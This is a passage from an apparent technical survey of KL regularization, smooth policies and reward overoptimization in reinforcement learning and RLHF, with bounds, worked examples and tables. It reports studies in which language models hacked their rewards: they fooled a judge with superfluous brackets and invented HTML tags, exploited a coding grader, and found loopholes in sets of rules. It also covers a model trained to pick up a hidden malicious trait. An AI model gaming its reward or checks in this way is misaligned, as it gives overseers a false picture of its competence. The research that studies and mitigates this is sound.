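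Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often the same outcome appears in a group of samples, so rare correct answers receive more credit. In a grid with four equally good regions, the standard algorithm settled on one even with an entropy bonus, while the modified algorithm reached all four. The method requires recognizing when two responses have the same outcome, which is easier for grid positions than for long texts.

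### How much accuracy a safer model costs

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) directly measured the tradeoff between safety and performance, though in supervised training rather than reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how a language model can acquire a hidden trait from another model's output. They instructed a teacher model to behave maliciously, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed visible traces of the instruction. They then trained a student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to reproduce these sequences. After training, the student gave misaligned answers to almost 30% of ordinary questions, while the original model gave none.

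Liu and colleagues repeated the training with increasing weights on a KL penalty. They also tested a targeted penalty, which they call corridor regularization. It applies only when the student moves outside a narrow band along the direction of the malicious trait. The table gives averages over three training runs, with standard deviations for the misaligned rate.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the number task |
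|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% ± 2.4 | 99.9% |
| KL weight 0.5 | 26.3% ± 1.1 | 99.2% |
| KL weight 1 | 20.1% ± 3.8 | 96.4% |
| KL weight 1.5 | 13.6% ± 3.9 | 93.4% |
| KL weight 2 | 9.9% ± 5.2 | 91.1% |
| KL weight 5 | 3.6% ± 3.2 | 87.6% |
| Corridor regularization | 6.5% ± 5.3 | 99.9% |

Over the whole range, the KL penalty reduced the rate of misaligned answers by about two percentage points for each point of accuracy lost. The weights are not comparable with the values of β above, because here the penalty is balanced against a prediction error instead of a reward. The misaligned rates are rough, since each evaluation used only 160 responses and the runs varied considerably. The loss of accuracy is much clearer, and the targeted penalty avoided almost all of it.

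Critics can cite the experiment as evidence that a general penalty is wasteful, because it resists every change to the model, including those the task requires, when only one is harmful. Defenders can answer that corridor regularization works because its designers know which trait to look for and can measure it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unknown traits, poor measurements and models that evade the measured direction remain open problems. A KL penalty doesn't require anyone to identify the harm in advance, but in this experiment that generality lowered accuracy by about 12 points at the strongest setting.

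## Does smooth behaviour limit harm?

Losing some accuracy to regularization might be worthwhile if smooth behaviour limited harm. Sceptics can reply that a greedy policy is already stable in the way that matters, because a small value error barely lowers its reward even when the error changes its actions completely.

### What a greedy policy already guarantees

In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) built on a 1987 result by Bertsekas to prove that small errors in value estimates cannot make a greedy policy perform arbitrarily badly.

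Suppose no estimated Q-value is wrong by more than δ. The greedy policy's choice has at least as high an estimate as the best action, so its true Q-value is at most 2δ lower. The agent then moves to another state, where it can lose value again. If L is the largest loss from any state, L ≤ 2δ + γL, and therefore

L ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ)

With a value error of δ = 0.02 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent loses at most 4 out of a possible 100 in discounted return when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks to zero as the error does, even if the agent's actions change abruptly.

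A softmax policy has a weaker guarantee of this kind. *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023), a set of lecture notes, shows that a policy that falls short of the greedy choice by up to ε in each state can lose a further ε/(1 − γ). A softmax policy over n actions falls short by at most β log n, which gives a bound of

(2δ + β log n)/(1 − γ)

With two actions and β = 0.1, the bound rises from 4 to 10.9. So if the Q-values measure everything that matters, smoothing does not improve the worst-case guarantee.

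The greedy policy's reward can still jump when the estimates are already wrong, which is a point in favour of smoothing. Two actions with equal estimates can then differ in true value by up to 2δ, so a tiny further change in the estimates can switch the policy from one to the other. Even after such a jump, the loss stays within the bound.

A more serious problem is that developers rarely know δ, because they do not know the correct Q-values. Singh and Yee point out that developers can bound δ by taking the largest amount by which the estimates violate the Bellman equation and dividing it by 1 − γ. This calculation uses the reward the agent was given, so it cannot reveal that the reward is wrong.

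Singh and Yee also warn that a policy can lose little discounted reward and still be far from succeeding. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away and nothing otherwise. At γ = 0.9, the goal is worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, at the start. A policy that never reaches the goal therefore loses about 0.005, and the greedy bound allows a loss that large with value errors as small as 0.0003.

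### Harms that the Q-values leave out

Smoothing can help when an action causes harm that its Q-value does not include. Let c(a) be this harm, between 0 and C. If a value error moves the policy by a total variation distance of u, the expected harm changes by at most C · u, because at worst the error shifts probability u from harmless actions to the most harmful ones.

Suppose a customer-service agent can fix a problem with either of two actions, and its reward measures only whether the problem is fixed. The actions have values of 1.00 and 0.99, but the second also exposes the customer's private data, a harm of 10. The table shows the expected harm before and after the agent overestimates the second action's value by 0.02.

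| Policy | Correct estimates | After the error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Softmax, β = 0.1, uniform reference | 4.75 | 5.25 | 0.50 |
| Softmax, β = 0.1, reference takes the first action 90% of the time | 0.91 | 1.09 | 0.18 |

A developer who tested the greedy agent before the error would find no harm, but that result would be badly misleading after it. The softmax agent's test result would stay roughly valid. But with a uniform reference, the softmax agent exposes private data almost half the time even when its estimates are correct. If the first action had been the harmful one, the same error would have made the greedy agent safe. If each action is equally likely to be harmful, both agents cause an average harm of 5, so smoothing makes the harm more predictable without reducing the average.

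Continuity limits only how far value errors can move the agent from the policy it would follow without them, and that error-free policy may already be harmful. Xu considers a training reward that omits part of what people want. Suppose the trained policy sometimes reaches a state where one action is optimal under the training reward and does better on the omitted part than the policy does on average. Xu proves that the policy then scores strictly lower under the full reward than it could. This happens even with perfect value estimates, so a bound on the effect of value errors does not prevent this loss.

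The harm bound is also uninformative unless δ is small compared with β. Since u is at most δ/(2β), the change is at most Cδ/(2β), a bound that reaches C once δ is twice β. To guarantee a change of at most 0.1 in the example, with C = 10 and δ = 0.02, the developer would need β = 1. At that temperature, a difference of 0.01 in value hardly affects the choice.

For rare but severe harms, the limit on how much each action's probability can grow is much more useful than the total variation bound. An error multiplies every probability by at most exp(2δ/β), so it multiplies the expected harm by at most the same factor, however large C is. Suppose an action causes 1,000,000 units of harm and the error-free policy takes it once in a million decisions, for an expected harm of 1. With δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the total variation bound allows the expected harm to rise by 50,000, while the limit on each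 action keeps it below 1.23.

### How changes build up over many steps

These bounds cover a single decision. Over a sequence, an early change can also lead the agent to different states. To see how much, imagine running the original and the changed policy side by side from the same starting state. In each state, one can draw their two actions together so that they differ with probability at most u = δ/(2β). As long as the actions agree, both copies can move to the same next state. They agree for T steps with probability at least (1 − u)^T, so the total variation distance between their complete histories satisfies

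TV ≤ 1 − (1 − u)^T ≤ T · u

*Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) uses this side-by-side argument to compare the states that two policies reach. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) also obtains a sum over steps, but it uses a policy that follows one rule up to some step and the other from then on.

The linear bound holds for any two policies. For softmax policies, KL divergence gives a better one. The earlier quadratic calculation limits the KL divergence between the changed and the original policy to δ²/(2β²) in each state. KL divergences add up over steps, so the divergence between complete histories is at most Tδ²/(2β²). Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation distance to the square root of half the KL divergence, then gives

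TV ≤ √T · δ/(2β) = √T · u

At u = 0.05, the linear bound becomes uninformative after 20 steps, and this one after 400. After 100 steps, this bound is 0.5. If the agent faces the two-action choice 100 times, with the two value estimates each off by 0.01 in opposite directions, the actual distance is about 0.38.

These bounds suit a harm that can happen only once, such as an irreversible accident. When harm can recur at every step, it accumulates faster. A changed action can alter later harm by up to C/(1 − γ), and the agent has about 1/(1 − γ) effective steps at which to make such a change. The total discounted harm therefore changes by at most

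C · u/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 this bound is 10,000 · C · u, but the total harm can never exceed 100 · C, so the bound is informative only when u is below 0.01. A change in the reward can produce a value error 1/(1 − γ) times as large, which adds a third factor of 1/(1 − γ) to the bound. At β = 0.1, changing the reward by 0.00002 per step is enough to make the bound useless.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove a bound of this type for costs that developers record separately from the reward. Their bound uses the average total variation distance over the states that the old policy visits, which can be much smaller than the worst case, but it still has a correction that grows with 1/(1 − γ)². They acknowledge that penalties large enough to satisfy the bound would allow only small updates when the discount factor is close to 1.

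Their practical algorithm instead limits the average KL divergence of each update to some K and applies an approximate constraint on the cost. In the worst case, the cost can exceed its limit by

√(2K) · γ · A/(1 − γ)²

where A is the largest expected effect, in any state, of choosing one action from the new policy instead of the old one. With K = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the possible excess is 140, more than an agent could ever accumulate at a cost of 1 per step. Achiam and colleagues report that the algorithm enforced its constraints in simulated robot tasks, so the worst case is probably far from typical. But the algorithm needs a measurement of the cost. A developer who can measure a harm can constrain it directly, and smoothness matters most for the harms that nobody measures.

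The limit on the factor weakens much faster for a long sequence of actions. An error can multiply the probability of one particular sequence by exp(2δ/β) at every step, so after T steps the factor can reach

exp(2Tδ/β)

If δ is a tenth of β, this is 7.4 after 10 steps and about 485 million after 100. The guarantee is therefore weak for harms that require many coordinated actions, such as a long fraud.

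A harm that takes only one action is easier to bound. If the error-free policy takes the harmful action with probability at most q in every state, the changed policy takes it at least once in T steps with probability at most Tq · exp(2δ/β). With q = 10⁻⁶, T = 100 and the same errors, the bound is about 0.00012.

### How randomness creates risk

A smooth policy with a uniform reference also takes chances that a greedy policy would avoid. Consider a state with one safe action and 999 ruinous ones, each with a Q-value lower by 1. At β = 0.1, the probability of choosing a ruinous action is

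999 · exp(−10)/(1 + 999 · exp(−10)) = 4.3%

Each ruinous action is very unlikely, but there are many of them. If the agent faces this choice at every step, it has about a 99% chance of ruin within 100 steps. A greedy agent would never choose a ruinous action as long as its value errors stayed below 0.5.

A KL penalty can remove this risk without changing the temperature. If the reference policy gives the ruinous actions a total probability of 0.1% instead of 99.9%, the agent's chance of ruin over 100 steps falls to about 0.0005%. If the reference rules them out completely, the chance is zero, provided the reference has no faults of its own. Some theory, however, assumes a reference that excludes no action. Chen and colleagues, for example, require the reference to cover the whole action space so that they can analyse training.

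Real control tasks can have the same structure. Zhang and colleagues describe critical states in which only a narrow set of actions keeps a vehicle or aircraft under control, and a mistake can make recovery impossible. In one such state from their vehicle task, the car was about to leave its path. Q-values without entropy bonuses were highest for a small group of actions that would brake and steer the car back. The soft Q-values, learned from the same data, were highest in a region of actions that took it further off course.

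This happened because future entropy bonuses made a bad state look attractive, as described earlier. If a ruined agent keeps acting and has a thousand equally worthless actions, these bonuses total about 69 at β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, enough to offset a loss of nearly that much future reward.

### Ways to reduce the added risk

The simplest remedy is to lower the temperature. To keep the chance of ruin over T steps below a small value P, with n ruinous actions that are each worse by g, the temperature must be no higher than about

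β = g/log(nT/P)

For a 1% chance of ruin over 100 steps, this gives β = 0.062 in the example. The policy's sensitivity to value errors, 1/(2β), rises from 5 to about 8, which seems a small increase given that the risk falls from 99% to 1%. But the risk is still sensitive to errors. If the agent underestimates the safe action by 0.1 and overestimates the others by 0.1, the chance of ruin rises from 1% to 22%. A smaller gap also requires a proportionally lower temperature, so a gap of 0.1 would need β = 0.0062 and raise the sensitivity to about 80.

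Developers can instead mask the ruinous actions, removing them from the agent's options. The softmax over the remaining actions keeps the same Lipschitz constant, as long as the mask does not depend on the value estimates. Ruinous actions are easier to list in advance for a machine with known physical limits than for free-form text.

A third approach is to sample only among actions whose estimated values are close to the highest. In the example, a cutoff of 0.5 excludes every ruinous action as long as value errors stay below 0.25. But the policy is discontinuous at the cutoff. If slightly larger errors brought all 999 ruinous actions just inside the cutoff, their combined probability at β = 0.1 would jump from zero to 87%.

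A different penalty avoids this jump. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty of (β/2) · Σ π(a)² gives the policy

π(a) = max(0, (Q(a) − θ)/β)

where θ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This rule, known as sparsemax, gives an action zero probability if its estimate is at least β below the best one. An action that comes closer gains probability gradually. At β = 0.1, the agent in the example always takes the safe action if its value errors are at most 0.45.

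Sparsemax has weaker stability guarantees than softmax. An error of δ can move the policy by a total variation distance of up to kδ/(2β), where k is the largest number of actions with positive probability as the estimates change. An action's probability can also increase by an unlimited factor, since it can go from zero to positive.

The table compares these methods in the example. The errors in the third column lower the safe action's estimate by 0.1 and raise all the others by 0.1.

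| Method | Ruin within 100 steps | The same, with errors | Bound on total variation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | none |
| Softmax, β = 0.1 | 99% | over 99.9% | 5δ |
| Softmax, β = 0.062 | 1% | 22% | 8.1δ |
| Softmax, β = 0.1, reference gives ruinous actions 0.1% | 0.0005% | 0.003% | 5δ |
| Softmax, β = 0.1, ruinous actions masked | 0 | 0 | 5δ |
| Softmax, β = 0.1, cutoff at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
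| Sparsemax, β = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 5kδ |

Zhang and colleagues' SAC-AdaEnt reduces entropy only in critical states, which could in principle preserve randomness elsewhere. They do not propose it as a practical algorithm, because comparing its two sets of Q-values across all actions is unrealistic with many action dimensions.

A lower temperature, a cutoff and sparsemax all depend on the Q-values to separate ruinous actions from safe ones. They offer little protection when the Q-values are nearly equal because the reward omits the harm. Xu raises this concern about language models, where a softmax policy can give substantial probability to fabricated content that scores almost as well as a truthful answer. Then only a mask or a reference policy that avoids the harmful actions makes those actions less likely.

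## How wrong is the reward where optimization leads?

The guarantees for smooth policies all depend on δ, the largest value error in any state. Nobody knows δ when the reward comes from a model trained on human judgments. Developers usually train this reward model on comparisons between the reference policy's responses, so they can measure its accuracy on that policy's typical responses. Optimization then moves the agent towards responses with high scores, some of which score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

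### A small average error can hide a large one

Suppose a response has probability q under the reference policy and the reward model overestimates it by Δ. This mistake adds only qΔ to the average error on the reference policy's responses. It can still make the response the agent's usual choice if Δ exceeds about β log(1/q), the most that the KL penalty can cover. An average error of about

q · β log(1/q)

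is therefore enough to mislead a regularized agent, and this quantity shrinks towards zero as q does. At β = 0.1 and q = 10⁻⁶, it is 0.0000014. In the earlier example, an agent took an action that it overestimated by 2 in 99.8% of cases, although this error would add only 0.000002 to the average.

At any fixed temperature, no positive limit on the average error can by itself guarantee a good policy. A limit would help if every response had some minimum probability under the reference policy, because the largest error would then be at most the average error divided by that minimum. For language models, this minimum is far too small to be useful. One short text in an experiment described below had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the reference model.

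### When large errors are too common

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how rare large errors must be for KL regularization to work. They write the proxy reward U as the true reward V plus an error X, and look at how each varies over the reference policy's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function, so that for every c > 0

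exp(ct) · P(X > t) → ∞ as t grows

Power laws such as t⁻² are heavy-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and so is any quantity with an upper limit.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then some policies achieve an average proxy reward as high as one likes while their KL divergence from the reference is as close to zero as one likes. The proof moves a little probability very far into the tail. Assume that the reference policy's average proxy reward is 0, and choose a threshold t. The new policy gives the responses that score above t a total probability of c/t and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions. Since those responses each score more than t, the average rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

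(c/t) · log( 1/P(U > t) )

For a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so for any c this penalty vanishes as t increases while the gain remains. With an exponential tail, where P(U > t) = exp(−t), the logarithm equals t and the penalty stays near c.

For a concrete case, let the error exceed t with probability t⁻², for t of at least 1, and ignore the true reward for the moment. The average error is then 2, and one response in 100 million has an error above 10,000. Those responses average 20,000. Raising their total probability to 0.1% costs

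0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0105 nats

and adds about 20 to the average proxy reward. Higher thresholds give larger gains for less divergence:

| Threshold | Probability above it, reference | Probability above it, new policy | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1% | 0.0105 | 20 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 200 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.001% | 0.00024 | 2,000 |

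With an exponential tail, moving 0.1% of probability above 10,000 would cost about 10 nats and add only about 10.

If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, the first policy in the table can raise its average by at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. But the first policy also makes some rare responses 100,000 times as likely, and if some of those are very harmful, the agent can do much worse than the reference policy.

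Raising the temperature β does not help when U is heavy-tailed. The regularized optimum is normalized by Z, the average of exp(U/β) under the reference policy. For heavy-tailed U, Z is infinite at every temperature, so the penalized objective has no upper bound and no optimum exists.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where the text so far determines the state and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can then choose token probabilities that produce any desired distribution over texts.

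The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. An agent learns from the responses it samples, and it would rarely sample one that occurs once in 100 million cases. Kwa and colleagues expect that, with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In their informal model, an agent can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits errors, and how large those errors are. Once the errors are huge, the agent gets more proxy reward from a fixed amount of KL divergence by using less of it to improve quality and more to reach larger errors. They therefore think the true reward would probably end up close to the reference policy's.

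### When large errors are rare and unrelated to quality

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, regularized optimization does improve the true reward. The softmax formula shows why. The regularized optimum multiplies each response's probability by

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

When V and X are independent under the reference policy, the second factor changes only the distribution of the error. The true reward therefore has the same distribution it would have if the agent had optimized V at the same temperature.

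Suppose the true reward V and the error X are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. At β = 0.5, the regularized optimum has an average true reward of 2 and an average proxy reward of 4, at a KL divergence of 4 nats. With a perfect reward model, the agent would reach the same true reward at 2 nats. The error doubles the divergence needed to reach that reward and makes the agent look twice as good as it is, but does no other damage. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, its average grows without bound as β shrinks.

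Some light-tailed errors still require a high temperature. If the error exceeds t with probability exp(−t), Z is finite only when β is above 1.

Independence is a much stronger requirement. It fails, for example, if flattery raises a response's score and also makes the response worse. It can also fail when the error averages zero at every level of true reward, so that the proxy looks unbiased. Kwa and colleagues give an example of this in which the true reward is normally distributed, and the proxy's error has a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, and selecting more strictly for the proxy eventually stops raising the true reward.

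The same distinction between tails applies to an agent that selects responses with a proxy reward above some threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, almost every very high score comes from a large error. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses therefore falls back to the reference policy's average. A quantilizer that draws from a very small top fraction f would gain almost nothing in true reward, although it would still guarantee that no event becomes more than 1/f times as likely as under the reference policy.

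### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy than random tokens. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail.

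These samples say little about the far tail. In the power-law example, the gain came from responses that occur at most once in 100 million samples. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24 and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence of

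0.01 · (1,340 + log 0.01) ≈ 13.3 nats

The average reward would rise by only 0.019 or 0.026, depending on the sign of Llama's average reward, which differs between the paper's printed calculation and its result. With the same divergence of 13.3 nats, a policy could always choose from the best one in 600,000 of Llama's responses, so this exploit uses divergence very inefficiently. A better search might still find a more serious exploit.

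Scores can be light-tailed even when their errors are heavy-tailed, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. They expect heavy tails to be more common when rewards depend on real-world outcomes such as financial returns.

A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, and a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise is already capped. An event can then become at most exp(R/β) times more likely, as given earlier, but this limit is exp(100) when the reward range R is 10 and β is 0.1. Capping can also introduce a new error. If a developer clips the profits and losses that a trading agent learns from, the agent has no reason to avoid an enormous loss more than a moderate one.

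### How the true reward rises and then falls

In practice, more optimization often lowers the true reward, an effect known as overoptimization. This would never happen if errors were light-tailed and independent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human judgments, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They labeled comparisons with it, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and optimized language models against the proxies.

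The true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the curves well:

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b log d)

best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants a and b differ between the two formulas and depend on the size of the proxy model, among other things. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

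The formulas also show how far past the peak a developer can optimize before losing all of the gain in true reward. Under the first, the true reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Under the second, the gain is gone at four times the KL divergence at the peak. The developer can't see this decline because they observe only the proxy reward, which keeps rising.

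In these experiments, larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy rewards but no measurably higher true rewards than those trained without one. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty prevents overoptimization only when its weight happens to stop the policy near the point where the true reward peaks.

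Gao and colleagues note that independent normal errors would make the true reward rise steadily with the proxy, so the decline in true reward must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that large errors are correlated with low quality. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model, in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which use the formula for the regularized optimum to train the policy directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. That formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic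 curve in the KL divergence.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) traces part of the problem to the penalty itself. DPO's training objective contains a term that acts like a KL penalty while the policy is close to the reference. But DPO computes this term only on responses in its data set, which came from the reference policy. After the policy moves away, to where the reward is least reliable, the term no longer restrains responses missing from the data and can even push probability towards them. In an example with four actions, the term pulled in nearly the same direction as a true KL penalty at high β, but the two directions soon diverged as β fell and could become opposed.

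Researchers don't yet have a rule for how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the data and the divergence as separate budgets, with the eventual aim of deriving one.

### Judging a proxy by the reference policy

A proxy reward can be sensible for ordinary behaviour and useless elsewhere. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

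In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a few autonomous cars share a simulated highway with human drivers. The true goal is short travel times, and the proxy is average speed. The two go together under normal human driving, but when the autonomous cars were trained to maximize average speed, they blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so data on normal driving would not have revealed the flaw in the proxy.

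The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation there. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π₀ under π, minus 1. Laidlaw and colleagues compute it over the states and actions each policy visits. At r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, for example, a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4. The guarantee does not assume independence. A developer could estimate r by having people judge samples of the reference policy's behaviour, but the estimate is unreliable if most of the variation comes from a few extreme cases too rare to appear in the samples.

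The χ² divergence suits this purpose because it penalizes a policy much more than KL divergence does for making outcomes likelier when they are rare under the reference policy. Raising an event's probability from q to a much larger p adds about p log(p/q) to the KL divergence but about p²/q to the χ² divergence. Moving 0.1% of probability onto an event with q = 10⁻⁸ therefore gives a KL divergence of 0.0105 and a χ² divergence of 100. Changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times the square root of the χ² divergence. A χ² penalty therefore limits the effect of even a heavy-tailed error if the error's variance is finite. An error with the t⁻² tail has infinite variance, so this bound does not limit it.

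Laidlaw and colleagues penalize differences in the states visited because similar action probabilities can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

They compared the penalties on five tasks, each with a flawed proxy reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

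| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

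Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than its reference. The ordinary KL penalty prevented this in all five tasks, although in pandemic response and glucose control it gave essentially no improvement over the reference. For the language model, a whole response counts as one action, so penalizing actions and penalizing states are equivalent, and the difference between the two penalties' results is within the variation between runs. The penalized results use the weight that gave the highest true reward in each case, but a developer could not observe true reward in practice.

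### What the penalty prevented in recent experiments

Several experiments from 2026 compare training with and without a KL penalty when a language model can exploit its reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program checked the answers in one condition, and in the other a small language model that was given the correct answer scored them from 1 to 5. The table shows the true accuracy on test problems.

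| Model size and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the judge and no penalty, the models learned to produce superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge into giving high scores. The larger model became almost useless at mathematics. The KL penalty prevented that collapse, but accuracy stayed 17 points below what the larger model reached with the program and the same penalty. With the program, where there was little to exploit, the penalty cost the smaller model 8 points. Its benefit therefore depended on how easily the model could exploit the reward. (Another method from the same paper, which regularizes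 the gradient, beat the KL penalty in all four conditions.)

A penalty can also prevent exploitation by preventing learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models trained on coding tasks with an exploitable grader. Without regularization, the rate of reward hacking reached 49.8% under the system prompt used in training. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hacking but also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

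This can happen because the penalty depends on how rare a response is under the reference policy, not on whether it cheats. The penalty separates cheating from better solutions well only if cheating is much rarer than those solutions under the reference policy.

In other cases, a penalty only delays exploitation. If the optimal policy under the penalty still cheats most of the time, a penalized agent takes longer to learn that policy but reaches it with enough training. In the *ARMOR* experiment, penalties of up to β = 0.1 delayed a fall in accuracy but did not prevent it. The checker in that experiment was correct, however, and the model had learned patterns that did not carry over to new problems.

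In a third group of experiments, from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models earn points within systems of rules and can find loopholes in them. KL and entropy regularization changed the models' behaviour only marginally. Varying the deduction for bad outcomes from zero to twenty times the normal amount had a similarly limited effect. As long as the rules still offered some reward, the models kept finding loopholes that fitted the new constraints.

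Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested the theory in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. They trained a tiny language model to multiply single digits, with 64 problems and 100 possible answers. For each problem, the checker gave the same reward to the correct answer and one wrong answer. At every temperature, the regularized optimum therefore keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as before reinforcement learning. The wrong answer's share of the probability on accepted answers, averaged over problems, stays at exactly its initial value of 12.8%.

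Training without a penalty departed from the regularized optimum in both directions. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, the share of these answers fell to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97.4%. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so the checker's rejections of an answer on the other 63 problems trained the model to avoid it everywhere. The regularized optimum would have been worse here, because it keeps the share at 12.8%.

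When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16% over ten runs and ranged from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, it rose in every run, by an average of 60 percentage points. At that learning rate, the regularized optimum, with a share of about 13%, would have been far better than the result of unpenalized training.

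## When the reference policy has its own faults

In the multiplication experiment, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted answers under the regularized optimum because they made up the same share under the reference policy. A KL penalty keeps an agent close to its reference policy even when that policy is flawed. Some of the earlier guarantees hold no matter how poor the reference is, while others depend heavily on its quality.

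### What a flawed reference leaves intact

The bound of δ/(2β) on how far value errors can move the policy applies to any fixed reference, even one that behaves terribly.

The regularized optimum also never scores below the reference on the reward used in training. Copying the reference costs no penalty, so the optimum must do at least as well on the penalized objective. For a single decision, this means

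average Q under πᵦ ≥ average Q under π₀ + β · KL(πᵦ‖π₀)

The regularized policy gains at least β of proxy reward over the reference for each nat of divergence from it. This is a low standard when the reference is poor. The guarantee also applies only to the proxy reward, so the true reward can still fall below the reference's level.

### How a tiny change in the reference can change the policy

If one action's Q-value exceeds that of every other action by 2 and β = 0.1, the agent multiplies the reference policy's odds for that action by exp(20), or about 485 million.

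| Reference's probability | Agent's probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.05% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 33% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.8% |

Raising the reference's probability from zero to one in a million changes the reference by a total variation distance of only 0.000001, but it changes the agent's behaviour almost completely. If the Q-values span a range of at most R, the policy is still continuous in the reference in the strict sense, because

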